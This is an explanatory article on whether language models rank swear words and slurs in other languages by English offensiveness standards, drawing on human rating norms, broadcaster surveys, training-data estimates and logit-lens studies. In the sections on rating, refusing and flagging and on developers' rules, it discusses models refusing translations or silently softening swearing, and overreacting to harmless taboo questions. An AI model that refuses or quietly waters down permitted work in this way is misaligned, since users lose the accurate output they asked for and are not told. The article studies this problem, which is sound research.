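# Do language models judge offensive words in other languages by English standards?

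## Taboo words, offensiveness ratings and model harm judgments

Swear words with the same literal meaning can differ in strength between languages. The Spanish word *coño* names the female genitals, as the English c-word does, and some etymologists trace both to the same Latin noun. The c-word is one of the strongest swear words in English. According to Dictionary.com, Spanish speakers often use *coño* in everyday speech, with a force ranging from that of "damn" to that of the English f-word. In *Verbal dynamite*, the linguist Jean-Marc Dewaele writes that he knew the English word's French and Dutch relatives, which are "not nearly as powerful", and learned how strong the English word was when he repeated it aloud and a colleague jumped back.

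Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, encounter words like these in dozens of languages when they translate film dialogue, help moderate forums and grade the output of other models. All of these tasks require estimating how offensive a word is. Most of the models' safety training is in English, so a model that treats *coño* as a grave obscenity may be ranking Spanish words by how offensive their English equivalents are. Or it may overrate the offensiveness of swearing in every language, which would require a different remedy.

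### Taboo words and the two ways of rating them

A taboo word is one that speakers of a language consider unacceptable in most social situations. Taboo words include swear words, slurs (words that disparage people as members of a group), blasphemies, and many sexual and excretory words. Some taboo words are not insults. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "goddam", which has a fairly high taboo score but is certainly not a slur.

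Psychologists who study taboo words ask raters how offensive they personally find a word (offensiveness) and how unacceptable they believe it is in most social situations (tabooness). *Taboo language across the globe* (Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues, 2024), a study of taboo words in 17 countries, collected both ratings and reports that, among English words, they differed most for "sex" and "vagina". Few people find either word offensive, but people would avoid them in many social situations, such as at dinner. *Dutch taboo norms* draws a similar distinction between taboo words and insults, and classes the Dutch words for "erection", "orgasm" and "sperm" as taboo but not insulting.

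A model could correctly rank the same words differently for tabooness and offensiveness. A researcher who asks a model about offensiveness but compares its answers with human tabooness ratings will mistake those differences for errors. The human ratings come from rating norms, which are published averages of native speakers' ratings for a list of words. Sorting the words by these averages, from mildest to worst, gives the native ranking.

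### Rating, refusing and flagging

In the simplest task, a researcher gives a model a taboo word, a question and a rating scale, and records the number it returns. The best practice is to copy the human survey exactly, because if the wording differs, a gap between the model's ratings and people's could come from the question. *Machine individuality* (2026) copied the human surveys for 14 kinds of word rating. It even kept a scale that ran backwards in the original (1 for excited, 9 for calm) and reversed the answers afterwards.

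Users seldom ask for ratings, though. They ask for a translation of a rap lyric or a line of dialogue for an angry character, and the request includes a taboo word. The model may refuse the request, or it may soften the output by using a milder word, adding asterisks or attaching a warning. Softening is easy to miss in a count of refusals, and for a translator it may be worse than a refusal, since readers of the translation have no way to notice it.

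Flagging produces a verdict on a text, often from a classifier, a program that only sorts texts into categories. The classifier usually gives a toxicity score, which estimates from 0 to 1 how likely readers are to find the text toxic. The best-known source of these scores is Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw will run it only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) stress in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the score does not measure severity. If one word scores 0.9 and another 0.6, the classifier is more confident that the first is toxic, but speakers may not find it more offensive. Researchers pick a cut-off, such as 0.7, and treat everything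 above it as toxic.

The verdict can also come from a model judge, a language model that labels or scores texts in place of a human rater. Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard are specialised model judges that take a written policy as part of their input, so whoever writes the policy decides what counts as harm. Hartmann and colleagues point out that nobody carefully tracks versions of these policies.

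The same model can explain an offensive word, decide whether to use it, and judge text that contains it, but its answers need not be consistent. It might correctly explain that *coño* is mild in Madrid, decline to put it in a subtitle, and then, when used as a judge, flag a Spanish film script for containing it. One reason is that the inputs differ: the model may be given a bare word, a request with a purpose, or a passage with no speaker identified. The training also differs. The model learns to explain words mostly from ordinary text, but it learns to refuse from examples of when to do so, which may contain no Spanish swearing.

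Researchers have begun to design tests for this possibility. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026) gave five models native Bangla terms of abuse and asked them, in separate tests, to explain the terms and to rate their severity. They recorded whether each model got the meaning right, whether it repeated the expression, and whether it refused. Recording these separately shows when a model succeeds at one and fails at another. The repetition measure needs careful interpretation, because a model that quotes a word while explaining it at a user's request has arguably done nothing wrong. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a comparable split for cultural taboos in general, with separate sets of questions to test whether a model knows a taboo, whether it overreacts to harmless questions, and whether it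 can be led into a violation.

### How developers train these behaviours, and how much of it is English

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. What a model can tell a user about who says *coño* to whom comes largely from this stage. Few developers publish the mix of languages in their pretraining text, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it by having open models generate 100,000 random passages each and counting the languages. English made up 92.3% of the output from Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, and 74.9% and 73.4% from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, both from 2025. English made up 43.0% of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that many developers draw on.

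The method rests on a reasonable guess that models produce languages in roughly the proportions they trained on. Takase and Honda checked this against Llama 2, whose makers published its training mix, and found close agreement in the ranking of languages. *ÜberWeb* (2026) also puts the multilingual part of Llama 3.2's training data at 8%, in line with the estimate for its predecessor. But 8% of nine trillion tokens is about 720 billion, or around 100 billion for each supported language. The percentages therefore show which speakers' habits of speech had the most weight in training, but they don't imply that a model has seen little Spanish.

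Developers commonly filter text before pretraining, and some, including Google and DeepMind, have used the Perspective classifier to do it. If the classifier wrongly rates a word as toxic, the filter removes passages containing that word before a model can train on them.

Developers also use human preference data, for which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website of the same name that shows the two answers side by side and reveals which models wrote them only after the vote. Developers then adjust the model towards the kind of answer people choose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a second model to predict the choices and use its predictions as a reward. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and trains on the choices directly.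 If swearing comes up, the model can learn from the votes whether people dislike it in its replies.

English also leads in preference data, by a smaller margin. *mR3* (2025) uses a large open collection of preference votes that spans 126 languages, with 52% of it in English, 10% in Polish and 7% in Russian. Termignon and colleagues cite an older open set in which 1.5% of conversations are in French. Both collections are public, but the big companies probably hold far more multilingual votes than outsiders can inspect, as Termignon and colleagues say, so the English share in the preference data behind the leading commercial models is unknown.

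Safety examples are the most direct source of refusals. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, and similar-looking harmless requests paired with helpful answers, so that it learns to tell them apart. Without the harmless requests, a model tends to refuse because of a single alarming word. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes building both kinds of example in 60 languages, using templates with slots for local names and places, because the usual material is so heavily English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey of 144 safety datasets, 113 of which were exclusively in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, excluded papers that studied safety only in English, but English still dominated the rest. Red teaming, which means deliberately provoking a model into bad behaviour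 to find its weak points, is also mostly English-centred, according to *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026).

Finally, separate classifiers have their own training data. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists a Jigsaw competition that gave entrants English-labelled comments to train on and tested them on comments in six other languages. It also describes systems that translate a text into English and score it with an English classifier. A foreign word then gets the score of its English translation, and the translation can be poor. When the French president's wife called some protesters *sales connes*, British newspapers printed "dirty bitches". In *Brigitte Macron’s nasty little words*, Le Conte objects that the noun just means "stupid" and that the English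 doesn't capture the contempt. An English classifier given the newspapers' translation would score "dirty bitches" rather than what she said.

Model judges inherit the biases of their training, and the tests of their quality are also weighted towards English. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, English supplies 1,242 of the 2,205 comparisons, and no other language supplies more than 200. Using the same tool for training and evaluation can also hide its mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues trace how Perspective was used to label training data, filter pretraining text and then grade the finished models, so a model that shared Perspective's errors would look correct.

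### Level errors and order errors

English dominance at every stage makes it plausible that models rank foreign words by English standards, but it doesn't prove that they do. The most obvious evidence, a model rating a foreign word too harshly, can't prove it either. An imaginary language with three taboo words shows why, using invented ratings on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 7 (extremely offensive).

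| Word | Native speakers | English speakers, for the closest English word | Shifted model | Reordered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical swear word | 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Religious oath | 4 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Insult to someone's mother | 5 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 |

The shifted model rates every word 1.5 points higher than native speakers do but keeps the words in the same order. This is a level error (the ratings could also all be too low), and subtracting 1.5 from each score corrects it completely. The reordered model makes an order error, which means that it ranks the words differently from native speakers. It rates the mildest word as the worst, but its average score is 3.67, the same as the native average, so comparing averages would not reveal the error. No rescaling that keeps higher scores higher can correct the order, including subtracting a constant.

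Suppose a moderation system removes any word that scores 5 or more. According to native speakers' ratings, it should remove only the insult to the mother. With the shifted model's scores, it also removes the religious oath, which is too strict. With the reordered model's scores, it removes the anatomical word but allows the insult to the mother, which is the worst in the language.

The anatomical word's rating alone can't show whether English influenced a model. Both models rate the word above the native 2 and nearer to the English 6, but the shifted model also rates the religious oath higher, away from the English rating of 2. That model rates every word more harshly but keeps the native ranking. Only the reordered model has the English order, with the oath mildest and the anatomical word worst. Carry-over means that where a model's ranking departs from the native one, it follows the English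 one. A level error doesn't change the ranking, so only order errors can be evidence of carry-over.

Order errors don't prove that a model is applying English standards, because a model that had never encountered the insult to the mother might rank it too low out of ignorance. A large enough level error can also look like an order error when the scale has a maximum. For example, adding 4 points to each native score and capping the result at 7 gives the three words scores of 6, 7 and 7, so the oath and the worst insult tie. Ties at the maximum lose information about order, and a researcher who counts them as order errors will overcount those errors.

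Some human ratings can't be used to compare how offensive words are across languages. Sulpizio and colleagues had raters pick the most and least offensive word from sets of six, which scores each word only relative to the others on its own language's list. A score of 0.8 in both Italian and Thai need not mean equal offence, but a model's ranking of the words can still be compared with the human ranking within each language.

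## What speakers of different languages rate as most offensive

Until recently, researchers had little data to check a model's ranking of non-English taboo words against. Sulpizio and colleagues noted in 2024 that nearly all studies of taboo words were in English, so they ran the same procedure in 18 laboratories across 17 countries. The 13 languages were Cantonese, Dutch, English, Finnish, French, German, Italian, Mandarin, Serbian, Setswana, Slovenian, Spanish and Thai. English speakers took part in Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and the United States, and Spanish speakers in Chile and Spain.

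### How Sulpizio and colleagues collected the ratings

The researchers first asked 1,046 native speakers, at least 40 in each laboratory, to write down every taboo word they could think of. Speakers had no time limit and were urged not to censor themselves. For most earlier norms, researchers had chosen the words themselves, which risks leaving out any they don't think of as swearing. In most samples, speakers agreed on between 100 and 200 taboo words.

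Each laboratory then kept the words that at least 3% of its participants had produced, up to 252 words, and added one ordinary word for every two taboo words. In the second part of the study, 455 people aged 18 to 40 rated the words for offensiveness. Equally large groups rated them for tabooness and four other properties, including valence (how pleasant the thing named is) and arousal (how much excitement it evokes).

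Nobody gave a word a number. The researchers used best-worst scaling, which for offensiveness works like this:

1. A rater sees six words and picks the most offensive and the least offensive.
2. Those two picks settle nine of the fifteen possible comparisons among the six words. The most offensive word beats the other five, and the least offensive also loses to the remaining four.
3. Every word appears in 30 different sets of six, and software arranges the sets so that the same two words seldom meet twice.
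4. An algorithm turns the picks into a score for each word, from 0 (raters always picked it as the least offensive) to 1 (they always picked it as the most offensive).

Rating a full list of 252 taboo words and 126 ordinary ones on one property takes 1,890 of these trials, or 42 sessions of about 15 minutes each.

With this method, raters do not have to decide whether a word deserves a 5 or a 6, a question that two people with the same opinion may answer differently. However, a word's score depends on the other words in the list. If the researchers had added twenty vicious slurs to the Finnish list, raters would have picked the other Finnish words as most offensive less often, and those words would have scored lower even though speakers found them just as offensive. The top word in any list scores close to 1, whether speakers find it unspeakable or merely rude.

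The ordinary words help a little, because they give every list some words that hardly anyone minds. But the scores of Sulpizio and colleagues still aren't comparable between languages. They also can't show whether a model rates a whole language's words too harshly or too leniently, because a model that judged every Thai word too harshly would still put the words in the right order.

To test how reliable the rankings were, the team split each sample's raters into two random halves and scored the words separately for each half. For offensiveness and tabooness, the two sets of scores typically correlated at about 0.87, and above 0.8 in most samples, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scores also matched 35 older sets of word ratings about as well as the halves matched each other. Some samples were much less reliable, and the researchers advise anyone who relies on those languages to consider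 collecting more ratings.

These figures are good, but they cover whole lists, and a third of each list is ordinary words that are easy to tell from swearing. The order of two neighbouring words near the top is less certain, because raters saw each word only 30 times. If a model swaps the fourth and fifth worst words in Serbian, the mismatch could easily come from noise in the human scores.

Whether words are rated for offensiveness or tabooness makes a bigger difference. Among taboo words alone, the two ratings correlated at 0.71 on average, so they share only about half of their variation.

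### Where the worst words agree and where they differ

People in all 18 samples tended to rate taboo words as unpleasant (low in valence) and exciting (high in arousal). For each sample, Sulpizio and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the other 17 and used it to identify the taboo words from local people's ratings and the words' frequency in writing. The model's accuracy ranged from 75% in Setswana to 93% in British English, while labelling every word as taboo would have been right about two-thirds of the time. These results show that taboo words have a common emotional profile, but they provide little evidence about whether speakers of different languages rank the words similarly, because the model only had to separate taboo words from ordinary ones.

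The researchers read through the 20 most offensive and 20 most taboo words in each sample. In almost every sample, most of these were sexual words or slurs. The sexual words were nearly all about women: the female genitals, the listener's mother, or sex with the listener's mother. People had also listed words for the penis and for male prostitutes, and insults about the listener's father, but raters found these less offensive and none reached the top 20. Insults that refer to disabilities made the lists in most languages.

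The balance between sexual words and slurs varied by country. Slurs were prominent in the five English-speaking samples and in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Slovenia. Their targets reflected local history, with Americans listing slurs for Mexicans, the British for Pakistanis and Belgians for Arabs. Sexual words, including insults about the listener's family, dominated in Chile, China, Serbia, Singapore, Slovenia, Spain and Thailand. The two groups overlap, since Slovenia and Singapore, one of the English-speaking samples, are in both.

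Other differences appeared in fewer samples. Wishing death on the listener or their family ranked among the worst expressions in Australia, Belgium, Spain and the Cantonese-speaking sample. Words that the researchers translated as "stupid", "ugly" or "cheap type" ranked among the worst in Chile, Finland, Serbia, Thailand and the Cantonese-speaking sample, although an English speaker would hardly call "stupid" taboo.

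Blasphemy reached the top 20 only in Italy, although Spain and Chile also have long Catholic traditions. The researchers acknowledge a possible bias in their instructions, which gave insults and slurs as examples of taboo words but no blasphemies. This may have led people in every country to think of fewer religious oaths. It can't explain why Italy differed, because the Italian participants read a translation of the same instructions.

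Researchers can tell whether a model applies English standards to another language only by looking at expressions that its speakers rank differently from English speakers, such as Italian blasphemy or Serbian insults about mothers. Where the two rankings agree, a model that used the English one would make no mistakes.

The evidence for these differences is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Researchers compared the languages by reading the lists and sorting the words by meaning. Sulpizio and colleagues never calculated how closely the Thai ranking matches the English one, and they had good reason not to, because someone would have to decide which English word corresponds to each Thai word. Each laboratory supplied an English gloss for its words, but no one on the team knew all 13 languages, so nobody could check that the laboratories had translated by the same standard. The researchers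 say the glosses are there to help readers who don't know the language, and should be "treated very carefully for any form of quantitative analysis".

A local word glossed as "stupid" may have that meaning but be far ruder than the English word, as Le Conte said of the French insult that British newspapers mistranslated. In that case, the surprising result comes from the translation, and speakers of Thai or Finnish don't really consider stupidity a graver charge than English speakers do. A ranking of English equivalents based on these glosses would contain the same mistakes, so a researcher would need to have the translations checked before using it to test a model.

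There is a similar problem with *coño*. When the researchers grouped the ten most frequently listed words in each sample by meaning, words for the female genitals appeared in all 18 samples. This doesn't establish that *coño* is as offensive as the English word, because the group also included insults about the genitals of the listener's mother, and a word can come to mind quickly without being among the worst. The researchers also say they relied on their own intuition to group related words. Only the Spanish and Chilean offensiveness scores for *coño* itself would settle how offensive it is to those speakers.

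Participants were quick to list the most offensive words, but those words were rarer in large collections of written language. How often participants listed a word had almost no relation to how often it appears in writing (the average correlation was 0.03), although written frequency is a good guide to familiarity for ordinary words. Speakers know the most offensive words but avoid writing them. A language model therefore gets the fewest examples of the words whose ranking matters most, a difficulty for computational models that Sulpizio and colleagues also point out.

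### Norms for Dutch, French and Italian

Ratings on an ordinary numbered scale can show what best-worst scaling hides. For *Dutch taboo norms* (2017), psychologists in Rotterdam had 87 students rate 672 words, 202 of them taboo, on scales from 1 to 7. Every student rated every word for how taboo it is in general, how taboo it is to them personally, how insulting it is, and either its valence or its arousal. The ratings took about four hours. Averages from two halves of the group correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 on the taboo and insult scales.

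The taboo words averaged 3.59 for general taboo and 2.83 for personal taboo, so students thought society minded these words more than they themselves did. The psychologist Kristin Janschewitz had found the same gap in an earlier set of English norms. A model that accurately reports what society frowns on will therefore seem too strict when compared with people's reports of their own feelings.

In the Dutch data, ratings of general and personal taboo had a correlation of about 0.98. Sulpizio and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between tabooness and offensiveness, but the two figures were calculated differently. The Dutch figure includes 470 words that weren't chosen for being taboo, most of which scored near the bottom on both scales. The Dutch students also typed both ratings into the same row of a spreadsheet. In Sulpizio and colleagues' larger study, people rated one property per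 session, and the calculation covered only the taboo words. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to how much the choice of question matters within a list of swear words.

In the Dutch ratings, too, groups that broadly agreed on the order of the words differed in how high they rated them. Women gave the taboo words an average of 3.71 for general taboo and men gave them 3.37, though the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.97 across the whole list. Religious students rated the taboo words 3.41 for personal taboo, against 2.68 among the others, but the two groups hardly differed on general taboo. The religious students seem to have had much the same idea of the rules as the others but to have minded more when people broke them. There were only 18 religious students, 12 of them Christian, so this is weak evidence about religion.

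Sulpizio and colleagues found no systematic difference between men's and women's best-worst scores. This is consistent with women minding every word more than men do by the same amount, since that would not change the scores.

Dutch also has taboo words with no obvious English counterpart. Dutch speakers swear with the names of diseases, including cancer, tuberculosis and typhus, and combine them with other insults. The psychologists could translate a compound of "cancer" and "whore" only literally for English readers. "Cancer" isn't a swear word in English, so a ranking based on English equivalents would have to leave such words out or treat them as ordinary medical terms. A model that underrated them might be applying English standards, or it might not recognise them as swearing.

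The psychologists chose the 202 taboo words themselves, so their list reflects what they expected to be taboo. Their raters were psychology students at one university, and the Dutch speakers in the larger study lived in Belgium, so neither group represents the Dutch-speaking public as a whole.

Smaller norm sets exist for other languages. In *Norms of Emotional Valence, Arousal, Threat Value and Shock Value*, Bertels, Kolinsky and Morais (2009) had 166 people rate 80 spoken French words, only some of them taboo, on scales that included "shock value". Raters heard each word in a neutral voice and in a tone that matched its emotion. Few norm sets cover how a speaker says a word, but 80 words are too few to rank a language's swear words in detail.

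Italian has a separate taboo database, ITABOO. *EEG Based Decoding of the Perception and Regulation of Taboo Words*, a brain-recording experiment, drew 80 words from it. Their average valence was 4.25, compared with 2.19 for the experiment's ordinary negative words, so the taboo words were rated considerably less unpleasant. Experimenters pick words to suit their design, so this may not hold for Italian swearing in general. But the Dutch students likewise rated some sexual words as both taboo and fairly pleasant. Taboo words tend to have low valence, but not all do, and a model that equated "unpleasant" with "taboo" would misjudge the sexual vocabulary.

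### Whether English has a single ranking

Testing whether a model applies the English ranking of offensive words requires an English ranking, and English speakers agree on one substantially, but not entirely. Sulpizio and colleagues compared their five English-speaking samples on the words that the lists had in common. Offensiveness scores correlated above 0.70 for every pair of countries, and tabooness scores above 0.65. The correlations fall short of 1 partly because of noise, which would lower them even if two groups had identical opinions, but speakers may also differ over particular words.

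The best-known slur for Black people was extremely offensive in all five countries but less taboo in Britain than elsewhere. "Dick" was about equally taboo everywhere, but its offensiveness varied a lot. Americans found a common slur for people with learning disabilities more offensive but less taboo than Canadians and Australians did. Similarly, Spanish speakers in Spain and Chile considered a slur for gay men equally taboo, but those in Spain found it more offensive.

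*Social acquisition context matters*, a study of brain responses to taboo words, had American and British speakers rate a set of American taboo words and a set of British ones. Both groups rated both sets as much more taboo than ordinary negative words, but the Americans found the American words more taboo than the British ones. An English ranking that draws on American raters will therefore tend to place British swear words too low for British readers.

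Broadcasting regulators have surveyed far more people than psychologists have, but they ask what the public will tolerate on air, which is slightly different from how offensive a word is. Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026) describes a survey of 4,289 adults in the United Kingdom, as well as focus groups and interviews. At least 1,000 people rated how acceptable each of 183 words and phrases would be before and after 9pm, when British television may start to show adult material. Participants found swearing more acceptable than discriminatory language because swearing doesn't target a group. They rated references to race, nationality and ethnicity among the least acceptable, and were fairly relaxed about religious expressions used as exclamations.

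New Zealanders gave a similar order in September 2025. For the Broadcasting Standards Authority's *Language that may offend in broadcasting (2025)*, 1,501 adults judged 31 words and phrases. These are some of the shares who called an expression totally unacceptable in every kind of broadcast:

| Expression | Totally unacceptable | Rank out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| The best-known slur for Black people | 70% | 1 |
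| The c-word | 66% | 3 |
| A common slur for gay men | 59% | joint 5 |
| A blasphemy combining "Jesus Christ" with the f-word | 53% | 10 |
| The f-word alone | 38% | 27 |
| "Arsehole" | 31% | 29 |

These percentages measure how many people object to a word, not how strongly they object. A word that six people in ten would ban and the rest don't mind ranks above one that everybody mildly dislikes. The blasphemy is also a poor test of attitudes to religion because it contains the f-word. It did draw more objections than the f-word alone, so the name of Christ presumably adds to the offence.

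The two surveys and the lists from the five English-speaking samples support a rough English order, with racial slurs at or near the top and the f-word well below them. The c-word ranks with the slurs in New Zealand. The order in the middle varies by country. A researcher testing a model on Italian or Serbian would do well to rely on words that rank the same in every English-speaking country.

### How age, time and context change the ratings

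The psychologists' raters were young. Sulpizio and colleagues excluded people over 40 because the use of taboo language may vary with age, and the Dutch raters were students. Sulpizio and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a long study of swearing are probably harder to shock than other people. They add that a low score does not make a word acceptable to use.

The New Zealand survey included people over 60, so it gives some idea of what a young sample misses. The Broadcasting Standards Authority found that older men were generally the most tolerant group and older women the least. Young adults as a whole were close to the national average on most words, which is reassuring for the norms collected from young people. But RNZ's *The words New Zealanders are most offended by* reports that young women were at least 10 percentage points less accepting than young men of each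 of the seven worst words.

Some of the differences between groups concern particular words, and these can change the order of the ranking. RNZ reports that Māori respondents objected more than European or Asian New Zealanders did to a slur for Indians, a disability slur and "coconut", a slur for Pacific Islanders. Asian respondents were less accepting mainly of general profanity. Among Christians, 84% found the blasphemy unacceptable. A national average hides these differences, so a ranking can be accurate for New Zealand as a whole and wrong for many of the people who live there. Which group's judgments a model should follow is partly a question of values, so a survey cannot settle it.

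Rankings also change, sometimes within a few years. In the New Zealand survey, the blasphemy had dropped from third place to eleventh by 2021 (Broadcasting Standards Authority, 2022), and in 2025 it was tenth. Percentages are safer to compare than ranks, because the Authority adds and removes words between surveys. The share of people who found the blasphemy totally unacceptable fell from 64% in 2013 to 55% in 2018 and 46% in 2021, then rose to 53% in 2025. The share for the c-word rose from 57% to 66% between 2021 and 2025, which the Authority attributes partly to public arguments about the word, which a government minister had used in Parliament. Over the same four years, "mental" became more acceptable. According to *Public views on offensive language harden, racial slurs least accepted*, "bugger" caused national outrage in a car advertisement in 1999 but has long since dropped out of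 the worst words.

The Dutch ratings date from 2017 or earlier. If a current model disagrees with them about a few words, today's students might disagree with them too. But students' views are unlikely to have changed so much that a whole category of words moved from the bottom of the list to the top.

The most serious limitation is that the psychologists' raters mostly judged words on their own, with no speaker, listener or purpose. The Dutch students did note a context in which each word might be taboo or insulting, but they still gave each word only one rating per scale. Broadcasters can't ignore context, and Ofcom's participants said they judged an expression by its words, how it was broadcast, who said it and why. In New Zealand, the Broadcasting Standards Authority asked people about 31 expressions in 12 settings. On average, 56% found an expression fairly or totally unacceptable in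 late-evening stand-up comedy, and 75% did when the host of a breakfast radio show said it.

Context affects some words more than others, so a ranking of isolated words may not hold exactly in every setting. New Zealanders thought most words were worse in some settings than in others, but they found the f-word and its variants, and words about sexism or gender identity, especially inappropriate from hosts and presenters in factual programmes, on talkback radio and in sports commentary. The rating norms therefore suit a model that rates isolated words, but they are a weaker standard for one that has to subtitle a film or moderate a forum, where the same word may be a threat in one line and a joke in the next.

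Many languages have no comparable norms. Sulpizio and colleagues covered 13 languages, but not Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese or Russian, and they note that this kind of work is particularly hard in some communities. Coverage can also shrink. In 2025 the Broadcasting Standards Authority dropped the four Māori and Samoan expressions it had tested in 2021, leaving a list almost entirely in English.

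## The view that models carry the English ranking into other languages

A model could come to rank Spanish swear words by English standards without anyone training it to do so. The argument that this happens has four steps:

1. Developers write most of their safety examples and rules in English, so models learn which words to avoid mainly from English.
2. Inside a model, words with the same meaning in different languages have similar representations, and these lie close to English.
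3. Training on English examples therefore changes how the model behaves in other languages.
4. If a model learns from English that a word is extremely offensive, it will treat words with the same meaning in other languages as extremely offensive too, whatever their speakers think.

This view would explain how a model could misjudge swearing in a language for which it had no safety examples. It also predicts that models will rate *coño* as more offensive than it is and Italian blasphemy as less offensive than it is. Researchers have found good evidence for most of the argument, but the evidence is weakest for the last step, the only one about how offensive particular words are.

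### English in safety research and in developers' rules

Most publicly available safety datasets are only in English, and most safety research covers only English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published between 2020 and 2024 at the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops. They discarded those that weren't about safety and recorded which languages the rest covered. In 2020 they found six papers that studied only English and one that studied any other language. By 2024 the figures were 118 and 35. Mandarin Chinese came second to English, with about a tenth as many papers. About half of the English-only papers didn't name the language they studied, so a reader might assume the results hold for every language.

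Published research is an imperfect guide to what companies do. Yong and colleagues also looked at the leading models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Of 24 models whose developers had published a technical report, 20 supported many languages, but developers reported multilingual safety training and red teaming for only five. Other developers may have done this work without reporting it, and practices may have changed since.

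Yong and colleagues also give an example of what English data can miss. A Chinese word that literally means "dick" is a swear word in some settings but praise for a remarkable talent in others.

Developers' written rules on profanity are short. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It lists "crude language and profanity" among the behaviours that are off by default but that users can turn on, for example if they prefer that style in casual conversation. Businesses that build products on Claude can also change the default. The entry doesn't define profanity, rank any words or distinguish between languages. The constitution's example of a French speaker using a product whose owner has told Claude to respond only in formal English is about which language to reply in. The constitution also treats it as a fault for Claude to water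 down a task without telling the user why, which would cover silently softening the swearing in a translation.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe changes that include clearer principles for conversations with teenagers and for handling false premises, but none about profanity or differences between languages.

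These rules give the argument limited support, because a rule that only tells a model to avoid profanity doesn't rank words and so can't pass on an English ranking. However, the model still has to decide what counts as profanity. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the constitution's principles during training to critique and revise its own responses. When it critiques a Spanish answer that contains *coño*, it has to rely on its existing sense of how severe the word is. If that sense came from English, the training could reinforce it, and nothing in the entry on profanity would correct it.

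### Reading a model's intermediate layers as words

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which adjusts a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. After the last layer, the model converts these numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a technique called the logit lens, researchers apply the same conversion to the numbers from a middle layer to see roughly which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

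Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the logit lens to four open models from 2024. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the model produced the French nouns. Small grammatical words, such as the French for "the", did not appear in English first.

The researchers then had each model write 720 sentences and used another model, GPT-4o, to check whether an English equivalent of each word had appeared in the middle layers. For Mandarin, an equivalent had appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23. The Mandarin results are the clearest because Dutch and French share some spellings with English (the Dutch for "water" is also "water"), and the method can't tell which language such a word belongs to.

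Models differ in how much they rely on English. Schut and colleagues count one training language for Gemma 2 and 23 for Aya 23, and Aya 23 used English least. If the mix of training languages explains this, newer models trained on proportionally less English may rely on it less. But even Aya 23 went through English for two in five Mandarin words.

An English word in a middle layer might be a by-product that has no effect on what the model writes. To test this, Schut and colleagues used steering, which changes a model's internal numbers as it writes. To steer a model towards animals, for example, they took its numbers for sentences about animals, subtracted its numbers for other sentences, and added a multiple of the difference as it wrote. They tried this with 72 target words in five languages. Differences calculated from English sentences worked best, even when the model was writing in another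 language. If the representation were neutral between languages, differences calculated from any of the five should have worked about equally well.

The steering differences for the same topic were also similar across languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in exactly the same direction). Much of a topic's representation is therefore shared, although some is specific to each language.

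Schut and colleagues discuss other researchers who think that the shared representation is neutral between languages and merely lies closest to English words. Those researchers tested models on producing a single token, whereas Schut and colleagues had models write freely, which may explain some of the disagreement. Models trained heavily on Japanese have turned out to be centred on Japanese, so other models are probably centred on English because their training data contains so much of it.

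The disagreement matters for taboo words. If the representation is neutral, a model's rating of how offensive a word is could reflect usage in every language, with English having the most influence because it is the most common language in the training data. If the representation is English, the way Spanish speakers use a word might have much less influence.

Neither view settles what happens to swearing. The steering experiment targeted ordinary words, such as "bus", "fruit" and "thermodynamics". The check for English equivalents also accepted close synonyms and idiomatic translations, which is a serious problem for the argument because a model can work through English without using the ranking of the literal English equivalent. Suppose someone misses a train and shouts *coño*, and a model represents the word internally as "damn". The model has gone through English and arrived at about the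 right severity. It makes the predicted mistake only if it represents the word by its literal English equivalent.

Schut and colleagues did notice vulgar words in the middle layers. They report how frequent these were, as percentages, for each language the models were writing in:

| Language | Llama 3.1 | Mixtral | Aya 23 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.25 | 1.56 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| French | 11.25 | 3.91 | 2.97 | 0.31 |
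| German | 8.13 | 4.53 | 2.89 | 0.39 |
| Dutch | 18.35 | 5.21 | 3.44 | 0.31 |
| Mandarin | 7.19 | 10.19 | 2.69 | 0.38 |

The paper doesn't state what the percentages are a share of, so it is safer to compare the figures than to interpret any one of them. The sentences the models were writing could be innocent. For example, a crude Dutch word for the female genitals appeared in Llama 3.1's middle layers while it was writing in Dutch about a woman who enjoys shopping and chatting with her friends.

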